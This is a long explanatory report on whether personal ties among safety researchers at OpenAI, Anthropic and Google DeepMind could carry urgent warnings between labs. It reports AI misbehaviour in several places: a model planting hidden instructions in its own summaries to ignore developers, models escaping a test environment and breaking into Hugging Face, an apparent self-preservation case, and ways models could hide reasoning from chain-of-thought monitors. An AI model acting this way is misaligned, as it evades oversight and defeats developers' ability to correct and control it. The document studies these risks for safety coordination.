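# Personal ties among safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a channel for urgent warnings

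## What would a personal warning between AI labs have to get through?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete with one another and keep much of their work secret. Their safety researchers, who look for dangers in the models and try to reduce them, often know one another anyway. Some once worked for the same employer, and others have written papers together or signed the same open letters. These personal ties do not depend on any agreement between the companies, so a researcher might be able to use one to warn another lab when no official message would arrive in time. A warning here means a message that tells another lab about a danger it may face soon, in enough detail for the lab to act.

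The three labs that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Anthropic presents Claude in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as a practical tool that grows out of its research. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which combines two older labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

### A hypothetical case

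Suppose a safety researcher at one of these labs is reading logs on a Friday night. The lab's newest, unreleased model summarizes its own work so it can continue long tasks. The researcher finds that the model has been slipping instructions into those summaries, telling its later self to ignore messages from the developers. A rival lab trains its models in a similar way, so its model probably does the same. The researcher still has the phone number of a former colleague who works there.

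The people are invented, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that misbehaved in much the same way in 27 summaries that the company identified.

A phone call helps only if the researcher knows of the danger, judges it urgent, has permission to speak, reaches the right person, convinces that person, and gets the receiving lab to act.

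A safety researcher may not know about an urgent problem, because safety staff do different jobs and see different things. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend. Interpretability researchers examine its internal workings. Evaluation staff and red teams measure what it can do and try to make it fail. Anthropic has teams for alignment and interpretability, and a Frontier Red Team that studies what models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Safeguards staff build the protections around models in use, and Anthropic has a research team that works on monitoring for both misuse by people and unintended behaviour by models. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the work by stage instead: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while only staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.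 An interpretability researcher may never open the logs that show the Friday problem.

The right team may also notice a problem late. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of OpenAI's six incidents to October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both dates are exact, at least one incident went unnoticed for more than four months.

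Next the researcher has to decide whether the finding is worth taking up a rival researcher's time. Alarming behaviour can have a mundane cause. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, mention a case at Google DeepMind in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but investigators traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A false alarm wastes a few hours at the rival lab and makes the researcher's next warning somewhat less credible.

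The evidence is mixed on whether the rival's model shares the fault. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats serious misalignment in any frontier model as evidence about the others, because the theoretical causes, such as a training reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted, are not specific to one company's methods. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios and found weakness against adversarial inputs (prompts written to make a model misbehave) across all the model families. But *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found models with nearly identical reasoning scores that reacted in opposite ways when a user started from a false premise, and concluded that alignment is a design choice.

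That last result comes from models more than a year old and concerns sycophancy, a trait that developers can tune. No developer sets out to train a model that passes hidden instructions to itself, so shared causes look like the better guide for the Friday case, though they justify saying only "probably". The researcher can try prompts on the rival's public products, but only the rival can search its training logs.

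Getting permission may be the hardest step for a researcher who is willing to warn another lab. Lab employees typically sign an agreement not to reveal their employer's non-public information. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The safe course is to get approval from managers, lawyers, security or communications staff, who may be hard to reach on a Friday night.

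The warning also has to reach the right person. A former colleague may have changed teams or may work far from the people who run training, and an outsider's knowledge of who handles what can be out of date within weeks. Shah and Farquhar belong to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, but they report that Frontier Safety, the company's work on severe risks, is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. A month later, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies.

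Official contact addresses do not always help. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, so a message sent on Friday night might not be acknowledged until Wednesday. Its policy also excludes model behaviour, which the company asks people to report through dedicated channels.

If the former colleague does pick up, knowing the caller helps most in deciding whether to believe the warning. A message from a competitor might be a mistake or even a trick, and the colleague knows whether the caller tends to exaggerate. But the colleague must then persuade a manager who has never met the caller. NSRC's *Inter-Network Cooperation*, a set of training slides for network engineers, describes this kind of trust as transitive "with varying degrees", which fits this case because the manager may trust the caller less than the colleague does.

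Finally, somebody at the receiving lab has to act on the call, perhaps by stopping an expensive training run, even though the caller may not want the call mentioned. Organisations that regularly send warnings plan for recipients who don't act. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers security flaws the company finds in other companies' software, allows it to go ahead and disclose in some circumstances, including when the recipient cannot be reached, does not respond, or receives notice but fails to act with appropriate diligence.

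The chance that a warning succeeds is the product of the chances of its six steps, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. If every chance is nine in ten, an invented and rather generous figure, the total is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. A friend who always answers and is always convinced makes two of the steps certain, which raises the total to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the chance of getting permission is only one in two, the total with the same friend is about 36 per cent. Personal ties mainly help a researcher reach and convince a colleague. They help much less when the researcher isn't allowed to speak or the colleague has no power to stop anything.

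### How much a warning gives away

Permission depends heavily on what the researcher wants to say. Warnings fall into four kinds, according to how much secret detail they need.

| Kind of warning | In the Friday case | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Check your system for X" | Search your model's summaries for instructions to itself | Little, beyond a hint that the sender's lab has found some |
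| Description of the failure | What the model wrote, in what sort of task, and how often | That the lab has an unreleased model with this fault |
| Technical evidence | Logs, prompts and settings that let the rival reproduce the behaviour | How the lab trains and tests its models |
| Internal plans | The lab intends to release the model on Tuesday anyway | Timing and strategy |

A warning can be useful without revealing much secret detail. If the recipient has logs to search, "check your system for X" can be enough. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations, found similar incidents and encouraged other labs to run similar reviews. A warning needs to include internal plans mainly when the danger is something the sender's own employer is about to do, and a lab has the strongest commercial reason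 to keep those plans secret.

Personal ties ease this trade-off. Someone who has worked beside the sender for two years may run the search on a one-line hint, while a stranger will want logs before waking anyone up. Friends can therefore warn each other effectively while revealing less of their employers' secret information than strangers would have to.

### Friends and formal channels

The usual comparison is with computer security, where rival organisations routinely exchange urgent warnings. An attack on one internet provider often crosses the networks of others, so responders have to talk to competitors, and the NSRC slides show them doing so by e-mail, chat and telephone. A representative of TF-CSIRT, a European community of response teams, told dotmagazine (2024) that personal contacts hold the collaboration together most of the time. Responders also have agreed rules on what a recipient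 may pass on. Under the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, the global Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the sender labels information by colour, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. The *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes a label, AMBER+STRICT, that keeps information inside the recipient's organisation. The comparison is imperfect because a responder who warns of an attack is usually describing what an outsider did, whereas the researcher in the Friday case would be describing a fault in the employer's own unreleased product.

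The responders' experience suggests that a personal tie can speed up the response to a warning. Martínez, who heads a Latin American response team and sits on FIRST's board, writes that teams respond faster to an incident when they already trust each other. Former colleagues also share context and a vocabulary, and the one who receives the call can ask awkward follow-up questions straight away.

It is less clear how far a shared past produces that kind of trust. In Jisc's *Trust or Mutual Benefit?* (2022), a long-standing member of the response community concluded that "trust" was the wrong word for what he saw. Responders spent a little time helping one another, and more if it made their own lives easier. If he is right, an old friendship between researchers at two labs is an untested channel if they have not recently helped each other at work. Distance may matter too. In *Trusting Infrastructures*,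 a history of incident response, Slayton and Clarke argue that geographic proximity shaped who came to trust whom. If the same holds for AI, ties between OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, should be closer than ties from either to Google DeepMind's base in London. Size also strains trust. MacRae reports in *"Trust is the Key" to Improving Cybersecurity* that FIRST's first conference drew 60 people and its thirty-first more than 1,100, and that its chairman said at the latter that gaining trust had become harder.

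A formal channel is a route that the companies have agreed on, with named contacts and rules. Unlike a personal warning, a message sent through it has the sending lab's authority and leaves a record of who told whom and when. Someone is also on duty to receive it when a friend would be unreachable. The frontier labs already have an industry body for sharing safety and security information, the Frontier Model Forum. Two proposals from July 2026 would go further. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would establish who is responsible for the response before any incident happens, which is directly relevant to the last of the Friday steps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a dedicated organisation with joint response playbooks and ways for trusted peers to share incident details without exposing proprietary information about models.

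METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, has worked with all three labs and might be able to carry a warning between them, but it describes its job as gathering and publishing evidence, which is slower work than passing on a message overnight. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and it investigates incidents with the companies. It accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Since November 2026 it has also been one of four outside groups carrying out assessments within OpenAI, as the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

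Formal processes are often slow. Under the one OpenAI announced in September 2026 for reporting misbehaviour by its models, any employee may flag a case, and one whose managers overrule disclosure can appeal to senior leadership. According to Fried and Sabin, the target for a public report is six business days for a case that is ready, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases that involve third parties. Even if reviewers declared the Friday finding ready at once, the six-day target would fall on the Monday ten days later. A fault that probably extends to a rival's model could well count as complex. OpenAI may issue an initial notice sooner, and because these deadlines are for telling the public, it could in principle warn a competitor privately before then, but the process as Fried and Sabin describe it sets no deadline for such a warning.

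## Where have safety researchers moved, and what do they take with them?

The researcher in the Friday case can call a former colleague at a rival lab because AI staff change employers often. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, and founded Anthropic the next year. According to Fortune (2025), they left partly because they were concerned that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. From the start, Anthropic therefore employed people who had former colleagues at OpenAI.

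### Moves between the labs

The best-known later move is Jan Leike's. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month, taking a research programme with him as well as his acquaintances. In the announcement that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he said he would continue the superalignment mission there. His new team would work on supervising models whose output people cannot easily check, training strong models under weaker supervisors, and automating alignment research.

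Safety staff have since moved in several directions. The table lists some well-documented cases.

| Name | Route | Date | Role after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute | Left December 2023, started April 2024 | Research director, later chief scientist |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | May 2024 | Leader of an alignment research team |
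| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | March 2025 | Security research on AI models |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | November 2025 | Work on the design of Claude's character |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic | January 2026 | Member of the alignment team |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI | February 2026 | Head of Preparedness |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR | Left August 2026 | Independent assessment of AI companies |

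Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, against the main trend. He had worked on safety at Anthropic, and his new job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate". In principle, safety researchers at Anthropic could now take a warning about such a risk to a former colleague in the post where it would do most good. He held that post for about five months. The Next Web reported in August that he had moved to a narrower job, studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

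A contact's specialism matters as well as their employer. Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team. In her last year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependence or signs of mental distress. If OpenAI found that a new model was encouraging suicidal users, she would be an obvious person to call at Anthropic. She might only be able to pass along a warning about hidden instructions in a model's summaries.

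Some ties form during recruitment, before a researcher moves. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) mentions well over twenty hours of conversations with people at every level of Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers. Conversations on that scale introduce a researcher to a rival's staff even if the researcher does not move. Carlini committed to only one year, but he was still connected with Anthropic in 2026, when Willison (2026) passed on a report that he was meeting the US Commerce Department with two Anthropic managers, Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. Like Carlini, Orr came from Google DeepMind, where he was a director of engineering.

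People also join the labs from outside the industry. Graham once advised the British prime minister. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a large funder of AI safety work after almost seven years. Irving moved the other way, from a lab into government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he will leave the UK institute to start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area but will continue to advise the institute. Funders and government institutes deal with many organisations, so someone who has worked at one may know people at all three labs and could introduce researchers who don't know each other.

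Irving thinks safety efforts inside AI companies fall within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and admits that he had "AI lab blinders" on when he left DeepMind. If the same people move among the same few labs, they will understand each other's warnings quickly but may also overlook the same dangers.

### How many people move?

In its 2025 report on technology hiring, the venture capital firm SignalFire tried to measure how engineers move between the labs. Nolan (2025) gives the main results in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, against 78 per cent at DeepMind and 67 per cent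 at OpenAI.

SignalFire is an investor, and its ratios are for engineers in general. Safety researchers are a small minority of lab staff and may behave differently. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, since eight to one could mean eight engineers against one or 800 against 100. For warnings, the number of people who moved matters more than the balance, because a researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic can both call old colleagues and take calls from them.

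In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British data company, produced newer figures from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki's categories, such as research scientist and member of technical staff, probably include many safety researchers but do not separate them from everyone else. Zeki left out managers and executives, who are often the people with the power to act on a warning.

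Few people leave Anthropic, which in 2025 hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. Anthropic's ties to the other labs must therefore run mainly through people it has hired from them, and those labs have few former Anthropic staff to consult.

If safety researchers move between labs in roughly the same pattern as engineers, which is a guess, Anthropic has the most ties to the other two labs, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the fewest ties to each other. A researcher at OpenAI who knows nobody at Google DeepMind could ask a friend at Anthropic to pass a warning on, but the friend would also have to believe it and be free to repeat it.

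### People who left the labs altogether

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that he doubts politicians will find the will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at Anthropic, so Benton gives METR a personal tie to someone well placed to handle a warning there.

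Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR too. He worked there on the AGI Safety and Alignment team, where his job included stress-testing the alignment of models, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. These two would know whom to call if METR needed to reach either lab overnight.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew much more attention, with his announcement viewed more than 115 million times, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's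 valuation. That should make him more believable than a critic who still holds shares. But The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry, so his exit created no tie to another lab.

Coxon could still compare the two companies, which few people can do. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but felt locked in a race. If he is right, a caller would need more time to persuade a colleague at OpenAI that a danger was serious, and more time to persuade one at Anthropic that stopping was an option. This is one man's impression of two large companies, formed among people who train models.

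Several senior people left OpenAI in 2026. Stan reports that Johannes Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. In July he told staff he was leaving. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, had resigned a few days earlier, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

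David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, followed in the autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and improving its live monitoring of models.

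### What a leaver still knows

When a safety researcher leaves an organisation, former colleagues gain an acquaintance elsewhere, but the researcher loses access to current information about the old employer.

Losing access to the old lab does little harm if a researcher who has left only has to receive a warning. The former colleague in the Friday case can judge the caller and act at the new lab without current information from the old one. The loss matters more when the researcher wants to warn the old lab and has to work out whom to call. It matters most when the danger is inside the old lab and the researcher has to raise the alarm.

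A week after leaving, a safety researcher still knows which models are in training, which test results worried people and who was looking into them. But the lab has closed the researcher's accounts, so they can't check the logs or find out whether a fault has since been fixed. They can quickly miss major developments. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August 2026 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A researcher who left a week earlier might have known about the plan but could not have seen how the model behaved. Two weeks after his own departure, Benton wrote more generally that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

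Six months after a researcher leaves a lab, much of their technical knowledge is out of date. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, according to a memo seen by WIRED. A flaw the researcher remembers may be in a model that nobody uses any more. Some of what they knew in confidence may also have been published, since the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back certain strategically sensitive papers for six months. Google DeepMind also reportedly enforces non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, so a researcher bound by one joins a rival after much of their technical knowledge has gone out of date.

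A departing researcher's contacts also go out of date. Someone who left OpenAI at the end of January 2026 and tried in mid-August to warn it about a catastrophic risk would have found that Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam had all left. OpenAI had also disbanded the Mission Alignment team that Achiam once led. Scandinaro had arrived as Head of Preparedness in February and had already changed jobs. The person to ask for was Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. OpenAI said its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to her. Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before, so the former employee might well have known her without knowing that she was now in charge.

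Two years after a researcher leaves a fast-growing lab, most of its staff will be strangers to them. If a lab's headcount multiplies by *g* each year, then *t* years after someone leaves, at least 1 − 1/gᵗ of its staff must have joined since. The true share is higher, because the lab also replaces people who leave. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at roughly 152 per cent for Anthropic, 97 per cent for OpenAI and 27 per cent for Google DeepMind, so *g* is 2.52, 1.97 and 1.27. The table gives this minimum share.

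| Time since leaving | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| Six months | 37% | 29% | 11% |
| Two years | 84% | 74% | 38% |

These figures assume steady growth, but a large company cannot keep growing at Anthropic's rate for long, and safety teams may have grown more slowly than the rest of their companies. Even so, someone who left Anthropic or OpenAI two years ago has probably never met the person who reads the logs there now.

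Some of the knowledge researchers take with them lasts longer than two years. A researcher who has left still remembers how the old lab makes decisions and which former colleagues are careful. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what the most sought-after researchers bring beyond technical knowledge, including judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments.

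When researchers criticise a former employer, it can be hard to tell whether their judgment still holds or rests on old information. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, almost the same phrase he had used when he left in 2024. He may be right, but the remark doesn't show whether he had learned anything new about the company since leaving.

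A personal tie to a lab also depends on the contact still working there. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said such resignations had decimated the staff working on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Anyone at Anthropic who had counted on calling one of those eight at OpenAI needed to find another contact there.

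Group departures can also leave friends at the same company, where their friendship no longer connects two labs. John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and two fellow researchers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, soon followed him. None of the three was a safety researcher, but the same thing can happen with safety staff.

### Bitter exits and closed teams

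The leavers' statements give little sign that angry resignations ended friendships. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working in the same essay where he accused OpenAI of taking too little care. Carlini, who left because Google DeepMind had made it harder to get papers approved, stressed that he disagreed only with its leadership and praised the managers he dealt with day to day. Benton wrote that many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies want to do what is right for the world. But people tend to be polite in farewell posts, and those who fell out with their colleagues may not write one.

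The response to Coxon is better evidence. After he accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, two people still there, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, voluntarily and publicly backed some of his claims within a couple of days. Senior staff who are willing to do that would probably take his call.

After a bitter exit, the friend may still believe the leaver, but the friend's manager, who has read the resignation letter, may not. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his work, and that he had been neither the head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The company may only have wanted to correct some headlines, but a manager who remembered that reply might give less weight to a warning from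 Sharma.

Closing a team spreads contacts across the company but does not remove them from it. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team early in 2026, having already dissolved two safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven of the team's employees moved to other teams. OpenAI denies a later report that it disbanded Preparedness, but does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. In either case, a friend at another lab could still have reached the same people at OpenAI, but they might have been doing different work.

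The leaders of Preparedness are a good example. Aleksander Madry moved in 2024 to a job related to AI reasoning. Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head, became an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. Scandinaro then led Preparedness for five months. Just after each of these men changed jobs, his friends still had a contact at OpenAI, but that contact was no longer in charge of catastrophic risks.

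Scattering safety researchers across teams can also help. The Next Web presents the case that people may file warnings with a central team instead of acting on them, while specialists who work alongside engineers are closer to the models. A contact who once wrote risk assessments might now work beside the people who can stop a training run. But no single team has the whole picture, so someone whose problem involves both hacking and biology has to guess which specialist to call.

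People change jobs so often that it is hard to know where they work. Engels's profile on the MATS website still lists him at Google DeepMind. Barret Zoph, a research executive who does not work on safety, left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI, and by late August he was joining Google DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). A lab's leadership can change too. Also in August, Demis Hassabis said he would hand day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and become its chairman.

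Researchers usually keep their personal phone numbers when they change jobs. If a caller's information about roles at a lab is out of date, a friend who still works there can find the right person within a few minutes. A friend who has left the lab may not know who that is either.

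## Which papers, meetings and petitions connect researchers at rival labs?

Safety researchers who have never shared an employer may know one another from a joint paper, a workshop or a petition. Papers and petitions list names publicly, so these ties are easier to trace than friendships between former colleagues. But two people on the same list may talk every week or may never have exchanged a message.

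### A paper with authors from all three labs

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly asked developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to follow a model's reasoning (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read that text and flag signs of trouble, such as the phrase "Let's hack", which models sometimes write before cheating on a task.

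"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why developers can learn about a model's behavior by reading its written reasoning. On hard tasks the model needs the text as working memory, and on easier ones it tends to write out its reasoning anyway. According to the paper, this advantage could disappear. If developers do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, its reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Some new designs might also let models reason without writing anything down. Any lab could make one of these mistakes, and a lab that already had could usefully warn its rivals.

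Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Another six worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other 13 came from organizations including Meta, METR and two independent safety groups, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, were among the authors.

A much smaller group did most of the work. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, Tomek Korbak says that he wrote the paper with Mikita Balesni, and that Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind advised them. Korbak was at the UK institute and Balesni at Apollo, so neither writer worked for a competitor. Having outsiders write the paper may have made it easier for rivals to join in, since no lab had to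 sign up to another lab's paper.

It is less clear how these people came together. A history of the idea from the Stanford AI Lab says that papers of this kind, with dozens of authors, usually try to rescue a field after years of slow progress. This one appeared only four months after Baker and others introduced the term "CoT monitoring". According to the history, it probably began with informal conversations, likely in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but the true story may never be known.

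At least one tie seems to be older than the paper. A Google DeepMind technical report from April 2025 lists both Shah and Mikulik as authors, which suggests that they were colleagues before Mikulik appeared as Anthropic's senior author in July. If so, and if the Stanford account is right, existing personal ties helped to produce the paper, and it also created new ones.

The collaboration required much less trust than a warning would. The authors argued from published studies, so nobody had to reveal an unreleased model's behaviour to a competitor. They stated that the paper gave their own views and not necessarily those of their employers. They kept the recommendations mild enough for everyone to accept, asking developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account. They made no recommendation on whether companies should show users the full chain of thought.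 Shah later said in an online discussion that the authors would surely disagree about some of the paper's exact claims. Lab staff generally need their employer's approval to publish, and the authors had time to get it.

The paper seems to have worked as a slow kind of warning. Korbak says in his talk that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, has published a brief that recommends making monitorability a key metric in decisions about developing and deploying models. The labs might have done some of this anyway, because their researchers were already studying the subject. But an idea that probably started in conversation reached the formal channel under the names of people whom each lab already trusted.

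### What co-authorship can and cannot measure

A network map of these ties would normally join every pair of co-authors with a line. This paper alone would produce 11 × 6 + 11 × 5 + 6 × 5 = 151 lines between the three labs. Korbak's account of who did the work directly supports only three of them, those joining Baker, Mikulik and Shah. The number of real working relationships is probably somewhere in between, but the author list doesn't help estimate it because the other 36 names are in alphabetical order. Some of those people may have rewritten whole sections, while others may have read a draft and agreed to it.

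Four more people endorsed the paper without being authors, including Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then at Thinking Machines. They supported the argument, but they could have endorsed it without working with anyone at another lab. An OpenAI researcher with an urgent worry about unreadable reasoning would therefore do better to ask Baker for an introduction at Anthropic than to contact someone from Anthropic just because they are named on the paper.

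Other joint papers also leave it unclear how well their coauthors know each other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of unsolved questions about what the parts of a model compute, is by Lee Sharkey and 28 others, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. With so many coauthors, Nanda may know the other two well or may have worked on a different part. The joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 must have involved closer contact, but according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), each company tested only models that the other had already released.

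Some of the best evidence of ties between labs comes from papers written inside a single lab. In 2023 ten people at OpenAI wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about checking each step of a model's reasoning during training. By July 2026 at least two of them, Baker and Hunter Lightman, were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike and Teddy Lee were at Anthropic and Schulman was at Thinking Machines. Anyone sorting papers by printed affiliation would count this one as internal to OpenAI. But the ten wrote it as colleagues, so they probably know each other much better than most of the 41 do.

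Two studies have tried to map co-authorship across the field. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, analyses networks built from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. The students found the frontier labs "surprisingly insular" for organisations that produce so much research. Universities dominated the central positions. A small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the network, and many of them had switched between academia and industry in mid-career. The result is provisional, as the students asked readers to help check their data.

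A professor who has worked with two labs may be the natural go-between for them. The professor could make an introduction quickly, but a lab that shared the details would be disclosing a secret to a university.

The second study is far larger but is on a different question. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether people who study AI safety, such as deceptive models and loss of control, work with people who study AI ethics, such as bias and accountability. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove matches that weren't about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. For the author network, they dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people.

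Roytburg and Miller mainly measured homophily, the share of links that join two people in the same category, and found it was 83.1 per cent. Just 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two camps. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily to 85.8 per cent, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7 per cent.

None of these figures measures ties between companies, because Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by subject and ignored their employers. They also left out preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a conference to accept them. The labs publish much of their safety work this way, on their own websites. For example, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites a Google DeepMind technical report, an OpenAI system card, and several Anthropic studies from the company's research pages. A map that leaves out such work is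 bound to miss many of the people who would send or receive a warning.

The study is still relevant to warnings. A researcher who finds that a new model treats some group of users unfairly, or causes them other present-day harm, may work in ethics rather than safety. Safety researchers who know their counterparts at other labs may be little help in finding the right person. If ties between labs are as concentrated as ties between safety and ethics, which nobody has shown, a few resignations could cut many of them.

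### Where people meet

Conferences bring together staff from every lab, but they are too big to guarantee that any two safety researchers will meet. Only about 6 per cent of papers at the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, which include the big machine-learning meetings NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, dealt with safety or ethics, so researchers in those fields have to seek each other out.

Small workshops are better for passing on private warnings. On 20 July 2026, many of the most influential researchers on chain-of-thought monitoring met at a workshop to discuss the future of the method. Several of them worked on models already in use. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A workshop on catching misbehaving models was a very good occasion to mention the break-in privately. But anyone from OpenAI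 who attended may not have known about it, and a person who did know would have needed permission to mention it.

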